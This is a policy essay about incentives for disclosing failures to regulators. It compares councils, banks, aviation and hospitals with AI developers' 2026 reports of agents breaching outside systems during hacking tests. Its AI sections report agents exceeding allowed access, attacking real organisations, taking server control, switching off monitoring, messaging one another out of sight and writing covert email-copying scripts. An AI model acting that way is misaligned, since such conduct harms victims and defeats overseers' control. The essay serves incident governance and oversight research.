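When an English council can't balance its budget, its chief finance officer must issue a section 114 notice. The notice stops nearly all new spending and usually makes national news, and ministers may then send in commissioners. Council leaders therefore have strong reason to hope that the council's finances will improve before a notice is needed.

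Thurrock, a council east of London, borrowed more than £1 billion, mostly from other councils, and put much of it into companies that owned solar farms. For years it resisted journalists' attempts to get details. Ministers appointed commissioners in September 2022, and in December the council issued a section 114 notice and admitted a gap of roughly £470 million in that year's budget. The council had also claimed commercial confidentiality, and some of its leaders seem not to have understood how bad the investments were, so fear of commissioners does not explain all of the secrecy.

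The government has since relied more on a gentler option, Exceptional Financial Support. A council that asks for it can get permission to cover everyday costs by borrowing or selling property. The support generally comes with conditions, but often without commissioners. Three councils issued section 114 notices in 2023 and none did in 2024. The number receiving support rose from fewer than 20 in February 2024 to 30 a year later.

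One would expect this if councils come forward sooner when the response is milder. But their finances were also getting worse, so more of them would have needed help anyway. Borrowing to pay wages may also just delay the crisis. No one has shown that the councils that asked for support were franker about their problems than those that waited.

### Three explanations for the pattern

The table shows the direction of the effect in each case and three features that might explain it. The last column compares the consequences of reporting a problem with those of having someone else discover it.

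| Case | What changed | Effect on reporting | Could the authority check? | Was the reporter at risk? | Milder response to a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks' trading risk | Less capital | Less accurate | Yes, from later losses | Yes | Hardly |
| Portuguese loan losses | Sudden demand for capital | Longer delays | Yes, by inspection | Yes | Hardly |
| US banks' accounts | Stricter regulator | More corrections, though not voluntary | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
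| Federal Reserve loans | Financial crisis | Banks paid to avoid asking | Partly | Yes | No |
| US environmental violations | Recent enforcement | More reports, mostly minor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California workplaces | Random inspection | Fewer injuries; effect on candour unclear | Partly | Yes | Unknown |
| Danish aviation, 1997 | Release of reports | Half as many | Rarely | Yes | No |
| Danish aviation, 2001 | Protection and a duty to report | More | Rarely | Much less than before | Yes |
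| English hospitals | Threat of dismissal | False figures at some trusts | Yes, but auditors seldom did | Yes, the managers | Hardly |
| English councils | More use of gentler support | More requests for help | Yes | Yes | Often |

**Whether the authority can check a report** explains less about reporting than one might expect. Regulators could compare a bank's value at risk with its losses every day, but banks short of capital still understated their value at risk. Danish pilots reported near misses that the authority would probably never have heard about otherwise. Reporting seems to depend on whether somebody actually checks and whether unpleasant consequences soon follow. English waiting times could be checked, for example, but the spot checks covered only 41 trusts.

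Inspection helps to explain the American evidence. Companies reported more environmental violations after contact with the environmental agency, and banks corrected more errors under strict regulators. In both cases, officials had recently carried out inspections.

**Whether the reporter is the one at risk** explains the reporting better. The Danish figures support this most clearly, because the same profession reported much less when a report could embarrass its writer than when the law protected the writer. Hospital managers and weak banks had a lot to lose, and some of them distorted what they reported.

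Risk to the reporter doesn't always prevent reporting. American polluters are the exception here, since they reported themselves even though they still paid something. They may have expected the agency to catch them, or they may have reported mainly things that carried little risk, since many of the reports were about paperwork.

The explanation that fits the most cases is **whether a report brings a milder response than discovery**. A Portuguese bank that admitted a loss had to take it at the worst possible time, while a bank that was caught hiding one had to record much the same loss later. Hospital managers risked dismissal whether they admitted missing a target or falsified the figures, but those who falsified them had a good chance of not being caught. The polluters, the Danish pilots after 2001 and the English councils all had something to gain by reporting problems before others discovered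 them, and they reported more.

This explanation shouldn't be given too much weight on its own. In the cases it fits, something else also changed, such as the new legal duty in Denmark or worsening council budgets. The table has only ten rows, and a different choice of industries could change the tally. The explanation also overlaps with the one based on risk, because a milder response is one way to make reporting less risky, as it was under the Danish law.

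The explanation is weakest for serious problems, which step-in powers exist to deal with. The Audit Policy offered polluters lower penalties for both large and small violations, but they overwhelmingly reported small ones. A lower fine does not protect a company from lawsuits, angry customers or the cost of repairs. Danish pilots did report dangerous events, but the law had removed most of what they personally had to fear. No legislature could promise an AI developer the same protection, at least for a model too dangerous to leave running.

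## What AI developers have disclosed, how late and through whom

AI developers have a much shorter record of reporting than banks or hospitals. Most of it dates from the second half of 2026, when several developers admitted that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, usually during tests. The first admission came only after a victim had spoken up, and it prompted several of the others.

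### How one victim's report led to the rest

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity in its research systems. The following day OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service, and they asked Hugging Face about them. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned from this exchange that it was responsible.

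OpenAI made its disclosure on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests, and by 24 July it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three involved test environments from Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities. Anthropic's instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

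Irregular told the other developers it worked with about the problem in late July. Google learned from Irregular that in May its Gemini model had broken into three companies, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. CNN reported in August that Meta also had a case. Meta said its model had not escaped from a secure test or carried out an advanced attack, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

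OpenAI searched billions of its training and test runs and found that an agent researching medical spending had hacked a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It has since told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* adds that in May OpenAI's agents also hacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software written in the Ruby language.

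| Break-in | Date in 2026 | Developer found out | Private notice | Public disclosure | Legal duty to report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, by OpenAI's agents | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July | Disputed |
| Medicare portal, by an OpenAI agent | 19 June | By 12 August | Services Australia, 10 September | Australia's prime minister, 24 September | No Australian rule for AI developers |
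| RubyGems, by OpenAI's agents | May | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI, by September | Unclear |
| Three organisations, by Claude models | April onwards | 24 July | 27 July, though one was still out of reach on 30 July | Anthropic, 30 July | Disputed |
| Three companies, by Gemini | May | Late July, from Irregular | The companies and US federal authorities, dates not public | Wall Street Journal, by 19 September | Unclear |
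| One company, by a Meta model | Unclear | By late July, from Irregular | Unclear | August | Unclear |

Probably no law clearly required these disclosures. Since January 2026, California has required frontier developers to report certain incidents within 15 days, but only those involving death, injury or a risk of catastrophe. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers incidents during tests. Data-breach laws generally require the organisation that holds the data to report a break-in, which it can't do if it hasn't noticed one.

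### Where the time went

The next table breaks down the delays in the four cases with the clearest dates. Anthropic and Google gave only the month of their first incidents, so their figures are ranges.

| Break-in | Event to discovery | Discovery to telling the victim | Discovery to publication | Event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day | 1 day | 10 days |
| Medicare portal | At most 54 days | At least 29 days | At least 43 days | 97 days |
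| Claude, earliest incident | 85–114 days | 3 days | 6 days | 91–120 days |
| Gemini | About 50–90 days | Not public | About 50–60 days | About 110–140 days |

The AI Kill Switch Act would give developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident. Ignoring the bill's exemption for tests, Anthropic would have met that deadline with nine days to spare. OpenAI would have met it for the Hugging Face incident if it became aware only on 20 July. OpenAI's report on the Medicare breach would have been due by 27 August at the latest, but the company first told anyone in Australia two weeks after that. Whether Google would have met the deadline depends on when it told the federal authorities.

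But a 15-day deadline would have done little to shorten the longest delays, because most of that time passed before the developers knew about the incidents. Anthropic took at least 85 days to discover its earliest incident and three days to notify the victims. Finding old incidents is also expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on its search, or about $15 million a month. That could be a large expense for a start-up, though it is a small one for OpenAI.

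Manifold Security, which sells security for AI agents, has compiled a longer list, with 59 public reports of agents taking harmful actions that their operators did not intend, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. The median time from the agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, so the figure doesn't show how many companies would have missed a deadline that starts with discovery. By Manifold's measure, Anthropic was slower than average, although it published within a week of finding the incidents.

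### The Medicare breach and the Sydney hearing

The Medicare case is the clearest example of a developer knowing about a breach and waiting to report it. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published by Information Age, reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of government emails and messages. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. At 2:42 am on 10 September, the company emailed an address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public.

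Nobody at the agency noticed the email until Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later. Staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office learned of the breach on 19 September, and he announced it the following Thursday. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

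The government was therefore responsible for some of the delay. It also had its own reasons to keep the breach quiet, because an authority that is also the victim may be embarrassed by a report it ought to welcome. The agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement, and ministerial staff worried that the company might announce the breach first.

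At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, accepted that the company should have told those affected much sooner. He said it had waited to understand more of the facts, and had learned that it was better to notify people "even with partial information". He also said OpenAI would welcome a mandatory reporting regime, which the Australian government was considering.

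Early notice means that first accounts will sometimes be wrong. When Albanese announced the breach, he mentioned three other government websites that the agents might have used, and his deputy described that use as "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. By the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state sites, some of it non-public. Early notice is still useful because it lets officials act sooner, and they can correct errors later.

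### When a developer "knows"

OpenAI took nine days to discover the Hugging Face attack, but its staff had seen earlier signs of trouble. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed some and failed to act on others. Around 26 May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about a hacking test, and the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server that supplied software to the tests. It took the server offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed hacking tests two days later.

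Each of these dates gives a different deadline under a 15-day rule:

- If the clock had started on 26 May, a report would have been due by 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face.
- If it had started with the alarm on 27 June, the deadline would have been 12 July, in the middle of the attack.
- If it had started on 5 July, the deadline would have been 20 July, the day OpenAI worked out what had happened.

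OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board or realise why it mattered. If that is right, different people in the company each knew part of what had happened, and the authorities could have heard too late even if nobody hid anything. Penalties for concealment would not have solved this problem, but a rule that treats any responsible employee's knowledge as the company's might have made people pass on the warnings sooner.

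### Who noticed besides the developer

Hugging Face's example suggests that victims are a good second source, but they often don't know anything has happened. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had detected the break-in. Kwon agreed at the Sydney hearing that the Medicare breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. In another of Anthropic's incidents, Claude uploaded a malicious program to a public software library, and 15 real computers ran it. The library's automated security system removed it after about an hour, but Anthropic didn't learn of the incident until its own review.

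The attack on Hugging Face was also unusually easy to detect, because hundreds of agents took part. An authority that relies on victims to report will probably hear about the largest attacks and miss many smaller ones. A developer's chance of being detected, q in the earlier model, may therefore be fairly low even when its agents have broken into somebody else's computers.

Outside testers can fill part of this gap. Irregular knew about Google's incidents and told Google, but it had a reason to be discreet because its own environment had caused the problem. Journalists filled another part, as Google confirmed the break-ins only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Departing staff may have helped too. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic reported a fourth hacking incident after one of its researchers had resigned over safety, though the resignation may not have led to the report.

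Google said it had told the three companies and the federal authorities. It saw no need to tell the public, because Gemini had stopped on its own and done no damage. It compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company rewards outsiders who find weaknesses in its systems. The comparison is weak, since companies that offer bounties normally invite people to look. A developer can be candid with an authority without telling the public, and if Google told the authorities promptly, it may have been more candid with them than OpenAI was with Australia.

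### What the disclosures leave out

Developers that do report an incident tend to describe it in the mildest plausible terms. Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that connects a model to its tools). Google said that Gemini's behaviour was not misalignment. These descriptions are partly fair, because both models had been told to break into something and the test environment was faulty. But Anthropic also disclosed that in all four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and kept going.

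Many companies publish much less. Manifold found that only 24% of the incidents on its list came with a full account of the root cause, and 12% with the exact model and version. Without the version, another company can't easily tell whether it is running the same model.

On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, as Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. In one, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient", according to Forlini (2026) in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. The six did not include the Medicare breach, which the company had documented at least five weeks earlier. OpenAI has also promised to publish incidents that are "ready for disclosure" within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, but these deadlines leave it free to decide when an incident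 is ready.

What a developer publishes can also be used against it in court, so a developer that publishes less gives the state less to cite. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, which he called one of "80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He argued that nobody knows the true extent of the problem because OpenAI has not been open enough. But he also cited OpenAI's own report that agents working inside the company had been able to switch off monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI complained that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major developer has found.

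OpenAI kept publishing after the suit. Two days after it was filed, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI may have finished its report before the suit, so the disclosure is little evidence of how it will behave in future.

That week OpenAI also announced agreements with four outside evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will get access to material such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. OpenAI said the agreements support its commitments under the voluntary White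 House Accord, a rare case of a developer linking greater openness to a government request.

### Whether the June order made a difference

The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic came before all of these disclosures, so they may show whether it deterred developers from reporting. Any such effect should have been strongest on Anthropic, but the company published its three incidents 48 days after receiving the order and 30 days after the department lifted it. This counts against a very strong effect. However, Anthropic had three victims to notify, and OpenAI had just admitted something worse, so silence would have been risky and disclosure would have done Anthropic fairly little harm.

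The public reaction to the order doesn't settle the question either, since the open letter from cyber security leaders is evidence of what they thought of the order, not of what developers later reported. OpenAI said its delay over Medicare was due to the need to check facts, and Google said it stayed silent because there was no harm. Neither cited fear of an order, though a company with that fear would have little reason to admit it.

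Anthropic says a report by Amazon's researchers set off the order. If so, outside researchers who find a weakness may hesitate to report it, because the government might respond by switching off a model they use or sell. Some argue instead that Anthropic brought the order on itself by warning the public how good Mythos 5 was at hacking. If officials acted because of those warnings, other developers would learn to say less about what their models can do. Until the government publishes its reasons, developers and researchers can each assume the explanation that gives them more reason to stay quiet.

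The latest broad measure of developers' openness predates the order, so it cannot show what they disclosed afterwards. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators of what they publish about their models and practices. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), came out in December 2025. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford University (2025).

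Part of that fall may not reflect any change in behaviour. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the index had raised its standards for several indicators and that four of the 13 companies were new to it. If the four newcomers had averaged 20, for example, the other nine would have averaged about 49, and adding companies would have caused half of the fall. The index is also a poor measure of how openly developers report incidents, because a developer could describe its training data in detail and never mention a break-in.

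Even a new edition could not isolate the effect of the order. Every developer knew what had happened to Anthropic, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. The Hugging Face breach followed within weeks, and the European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. Both could also have affected what developers reported. Several of the incidents share a cause in Irregular's test environment, so they are not all independent.

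Comparing delays before and after June would be misleading too, because Manifold's list ran only to 30 October. An incident that began on 1 September could be on it only if the company disclosed it within 59 days, while one from July 2025 could have stayed secret for more than a year and still been included. Delays for recent incidents would therefore look shorter even if companies were no quicker to disclose them.

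The incidents most relevant to this question may never be disclosed. A developer that found a dangerous ability in an unreleased model, and told nobody for fear of a government order, would look the same to outsiders as one that had found nothing.

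## Writing the rules so that reports keep coming

A law can give an authority strong powers over AI developers and still make it worthwhile for them to report. Regulators of cartels, airlines, hospitals, banks and nuclear plants have had to get bad news from people who could suffer for giving it. Most of their methods either reduce what someone loses by reporting or make the authority more likely to find out even if that person doesn't report.

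### Leniency for the first to confess

A cartel is a group of companies that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers. In August 1993 the US Justice Department promised that the first member to confess before an investigation had begun would escape criminal prosecution. Its directors and employees would escape too if they admitted their part and cooperated. The other members can at best negotiate a lower fine, so each has to worry that another will confess first.

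Nathan Miller tested the effect in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), using the cartels that the department prosecuted over 20 years. He reasoned that if leniency helped the department find cartels, discoveries should jump soon after 1993. If it also discouraged companies from forming cartels, discoveries should later fall below their old level, because there would be fewer left to find. Discoveries did both, and his estimates imply that the detection rate rose by about 60% and that companies formed about 60% fewer cartels. Nobody can count the cartels that stayed secret, so these figures depend on his model. The department was also pursuing more international cartels and larger fines in those years.

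Leniency would work better where several organisations know about the same problem, because a developer that hides a fault alone has no accomplice who might report it. When Irregular's faulty test environment gave several developers' models access to the internet, for example, each company could have reported the others. An AI law could also exempt the first engineer who reports a fault from personal penalties, so that managers would have to worry about their own staff reporting them.

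Leniency can cover only the punishment, not the restrictions needed to contain a dangerous model. A statute could waive the fine for a developer that reports a fault within 72 hours and impose the full fine on one that gets caught. Without the deadline, a company might wait to confess until someone was about to expose it. Since 2022, the Justice Department has required companies seeking leniency to report a cartel promptly after discovering it.

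### Protection for the person who reports

In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain on its way into Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had misread the same approach instructions six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground, but their warning had not reached the pilots who crashed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a programme to collect reports of near misses. Pilots were wary of it because the FAA could suspend their licences, so since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System instead.

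A pilot sends NASA a form with a tear-off strip that carries the pilot's name. Analysts read the report, call the pilot if they need more detail, then return the strip and keep no copy of the name. If the FAA later finds that the pilot broke a rule, it can record the violation but won't suspend the licence or impose a fine, as long as four conditions hold:

- the pilot filed the report within 10 days of the violation, or of learning about it;
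- the violation was not deliberate;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

NASA has received more than two million reports in this way. They reveal hazards that nobody else would have noticed, but they can't show how common a hazard is, because pilots choose what to report. Analysts also can't ask follow-up questions after returning the identification strip to the pilot. NASA can warn the FAA about a badly designed approach but can't make the FAA change it.

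This would suit an engineer who accidentally connected a test machine to the internet. But the FAA's promise binds only the FAA, so an employer could still dismiss someone who reports. An AI version would also have to stop the company from retaliating. Like Denmark's law, it would encourage reports from individuals more than from companies.

### Investigators who cannot punish

England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which began work in October 2023, investigates failures in hospitals but can't prosecute, fine or discipline anyone. It can enter premises, take documents and require people to answer questions. The law prohibits it from passing on what they said, with a few exceptions. The High Court can order disclosure if the interests of justice outweigh the harm to future investigations, and the body can disclose information to deal with a serious and continuing risk to patients.

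The protection does not cover the hospital's own records. If a nurse tells an investigator that she gave the wrong dose, a court will not normally see her statement, but it can still see the drug chart. A patient's family may therefore learn what happened but not why, which may be what they most want to know.

The arrangement also depends on staff believing that the investigators will stay separate from the regulator. In July 2025 a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended moving the body into the Care Quality Commission, which can cancel a hospital's registration. Even if the statements stayed protected, a nurse might reasonably hesitate to confide in investigators who work for the same organisation as the people who could close her ward.

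An AI investigator of this kind could have interviewed the staff who dismissed OpenAI's early alarms before the Hugging Face breach. METR did speak to OpenAI researchers, but no law protected what they said from a lawsuit.

### Supervision in private, and peer review

Communications between American bank supervisors and a bank's managers normally stay private. The regulator owns its examination reports, and the bank generally may not disclose them. If a shareholder sues, the regulator can claim the bank examination privilege, which protects the examiners' opinions but not the underlying facts. A judge can override the privilege for good reason. Another rule lets a bank show its lawyers' advice to a supervisor and keep the right to withhold it from everyone else. An AI law could copy this rule almost word for word. This would be useful because a developer's most candid account of an incident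 may be in a memo to its lawyers.

Secrecy can also hide supervisors' failure to act. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank counted 31 unresolved supervisory findings when the bank failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Depositors did not know about the findings, so they could not press the bank to fix the problems or ask why supervisors had not acted.

American nuclear companies examine one another's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies spends a couple of weeks observing how a plant works. The institute then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and tells the company's chief executive the rating. It does not publish the ratings, but chief executives see their rivals' ratings at a private annual meeting,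 and the industry's insurer considers the ratings when setting premiums.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations cannot legally shut a plant. Joseph Rees recounts in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that it pressed Philadelphia Electric about Peach Bottom for years with little effect before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant. Private criticism seems to work best when a regulator with stronger powers can step in if it is ignored.

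AI developers have less reason to help one another than nuclear operators did. The operators rarely competed for the same customers when they set up the institute, and each feared that another accident would turn the public against all of them. An AI developer might hope that a rival's accident would bring it new customers. It would also be reluctant to let a rival's engineers watch its research for two weeks. Peer review might still work for narrow subjects with few commercial secrets, such as how to isolate a hacking test.

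### A duty of candour backed by prison

Britain's Public Office (Accountability) Bill takes a harsher approach. It is known as the Hillsborough Law after the 1989 crush at a football stadium in Sheffield, which killed 97 people (Alton, 2026, *The Hillsborough Bill*) and which the police falsely blamed on the fans.

The duty has two stages, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026). A public body or official must tell an inquiry or inquest if they have reason to think they hold relevant information. Once the person leading the inquiry gives them a direction, they must also provide that information, point out what is most significant and correct any errors, "without favour to their own" position. The head of the organisation must take all reasonable steps to make sure it complies. Anyone who fails in the duty in order to impede an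 inquiry, or who recklessly fails in its second stage, can go to prison for up to two years.

Somers-Joce (2025) explains in *A New Chapter for Governmental Candour* that this duty starts earlier than most existing ones, which apply only when somebody asks for the information. But it still applies only when there is an inquiry or an inquest. An official who knows about a danger that nobody is investigating has no duty under this part of the bill to mention it. According to the Ministry of Justice's notes, public bodies also need not search their files just in case something is relevant.

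The duty would cover private companies that had health and safety responsibilities in connection with the incident, or that had a direct contract to provide a public authority with a service that had a significant impact on the public. A developer that sold a faulty model directly to the National Health Service could have to answer candidly. If the health service had instead bought the model as part of another company's software, the developer might escape the duty because it had no direct contract.

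MPs approved the bill in July 2026 after a long dispute over how it should apply to the intelligence services (Markson 2026, *Duty of candour*). Under the compromise, an intelligence officer gives secret information to the head of the agency, who passes it to the inquiry. The bill then went to the House of Lords, and Weightmans expected it to become law in late 2026 or early 2027 (*Hillsborough Law*). The UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* page still listed it as a bill on 26 November.

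Criminal penalties matter only if somebody enforces them. English hospitals have had a legal duty since 2014 to tell patients when treatment has seriously harmed them. The first prosecution came in 2020, when a court fined a Plymouth hospital trust £1,600 for failing to be open with the family of a woman who had died after an endoscopy. The threat of prison would be more frightening, but prosecutors would have to prove what an official intended, which is difficult when several people each left out a little.

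### Whistleblowers and other second sources

All these methods work better if the developer thinks the authority may learn of a problem from someone else, because that raises the chance of detection in the reporting inequality.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied who first exposed large corporate frauds in the United States. Employees exposed about 17% of the cases, more than the financial regulator or the auditors did. In health care, where someone who exposes fraud against the government can receive a share of the money recovered, employees exposed 41% of cases, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that rewards can work. Rewards can also tempt an employee to let a problem grow so that the reward will be larger, so a law that offers them should reduce the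 reward for employees who delay reporting.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill from 2025, would protect whistleblowers rather than reward them. It would cover employees and contractors who report a breach of federal law or a serious danger from AI, to the government or inside their company. Someone who lost a job for reporting could complain to the Labor Department, then go to court if the department took too long. The remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI law and will enter the House in January, also wants federal protection for AI whistleblowers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

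### How the AI laws compare

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to report "critical safety incidents". In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines. The AI Kill Switch Act, which is still a bill, names a different recipient for reports.

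| Text | What developers report | To whom, and how fast | Who else may see it | Can the receiver stop the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Mainly incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm; some deception by models | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; a suitable authority within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Attorney general, legislature, governor, other agencies and federal government; public sees only totals | No |
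| RAISE Act | Broadly the same | New office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | Public sees the office's annual reports | No, but the state can seek fines |
| EU AI Act and code | Serious harm to people, property, infrastructure or rights; serious security breaches | AI Office, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | National authorities where appropriate | Yes, the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model |
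| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Sabotaged shutdowns, concealment, loss of control, major harm | Homeland Security, within 15 days | Not the main concern of the bill | Yes |

Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). If a foreign intelligence service copies the weights and the developer notices the next day, before anyone has been hurt, the developer has nothing to report under that heading, although this is when a warning would help most. The legislature wrote in its findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that reporting should inform officials of "ongoing and emerging risks". Anthropic would make the theft itself reportable. Its 15-day reporting period would also start when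 the developer knew facts that would lead it to reasonably believe an incident had happened.

SB 53 does require developers to report one kind of warning sign, a model that deceives them to get around their controls. The National Law Review notes that this applies only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. These summaries are the nearest American equivalent to a bank's private reports to its supervisor, but Cal OES has no examiners at the company to check them.

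California has developers report incidents to an agency that can't stop their work, which should make them less afraid to report. But the law lets the state pass an incident report to the federal government, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. The Commerce Department could then use the report to justify an export-control order like the one against Anthropic. The report is exempt from California's public records law, which keeps it from journalists but doesn't protect it from prosecutors. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to McGuireWoods (2025).

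The EU's code sets more precise deadlines. A developer that has signed it should send a first report within 2 days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Reporting in stages lets the developer report before it fully understands the incident. The weakness is that the AI Office both receives the reports and supervises the developers, and the Commission it belongs to can take a model off the market.

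*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the American think tank CSIS, reports that Illinois's SB 315 requires an outside evaluation, while California and New York dropped that requirement before their laws were final. The evaluation adds a second source of information besides developers' own reports.

Whistleblower protection is uneven across these laws. California bans retaliation, requires large developers to keep an anonymous internal channel and pays the legal fees of whistleblowers who win in court, according to a second article in the National Law Review. But its new protections cover only employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical incidents. A product engineer who found evidence of danger in a log would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, and a contractor might have no protection. CSIS found no whistleblower protection in the RAISE Act. Since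 August 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office opened an anonymous channel for them in November 2025.

Members of the public can also report incidents in California, according to the copy of the bill published by Sidley Austin. Victims such as Hugging Face could therefore file reports, though only if they know which developer's agents attacked them.

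None of these texts appears to promise a milder response to a developer that reports first, or to bar officials from using its report to punish it. They also mostly cover accidents, while aviation learned a great deal from near misses. A separate channel for near misses could fill this gap. The AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, a House bill that Crowell & Moring describes, would support voluntary reporting of flaws and vulnerabilities. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the expertise to run such a channel, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which has already ordered a developer to cut off a model. A national laboratory would be a better choice if it could keep reports from enforcement officials, as NASA does. It would still need to pass on any report that showed imminent danger.

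### Protecting the statement but not the conduct

Protected reporting can shelter wrongdoers. A developer might rush to report a reckless test so that its worst admissions can't be used in court. Confidentiality also keeps the public ignorant of the risks it faces, and spares the authority embarrassment when it has failed to act on a warning. Families of people who died in English hospitals have good reason to distrust a system in which staff speak freely only in confidence.

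Rules meant to encourage reporting usually protect what someone says in a report but not what they did. ARI's plan for federal law follows this approach. No developer would face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone, but complying with the rules would not make it immune from lawsuits. If an AI developer reported, "We connected the test to the internet by mistake," prosecutors could use the network logs that show the connection but not the statement itself.

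This is hard to apply in practice, because prosecutors can learn from the report which logs to look at. If the law lets them use the report in this way, it protects the developer much less. If it doesn't, they may have to prove that they would have found the logs anyway. In 1990 an American appeals court set aside the convictions of Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran–Contra affair, because witnesses at his trial might have been influenced by testimony he had given to Congress under a promise of immunity. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

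For AI, the best rule would probably let prosecutors follow leads from a company's report but not from an individual engineer's report of an honest mistake. The company has more power than the engineer to prevent the problem and more to gain by hiding it. Officials should always be able to use either report to contain a danger. The protection should end if the report is knowingly false or the developer has destroyed the records needed to check it.

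The public also needs some information about incidents. California must publish anonymised totals each year, but totals reveal very little, and there are so few frontier developers that a more detailed description would often identify one. A law could instead require developers to tell victims at once. It could also let the authority publish the facts after, say, 90 days, without the staff's statements. The public could then learn that a model had broken into a hospital's computers without seeing the engineer's explanation.

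### Signs that reports are drying up

An authority can look for changes that usually accompany underreporting, since it can't count the unreported incidents themselves. Each change has an innocent explanation, so officials should worry most when several appear together.

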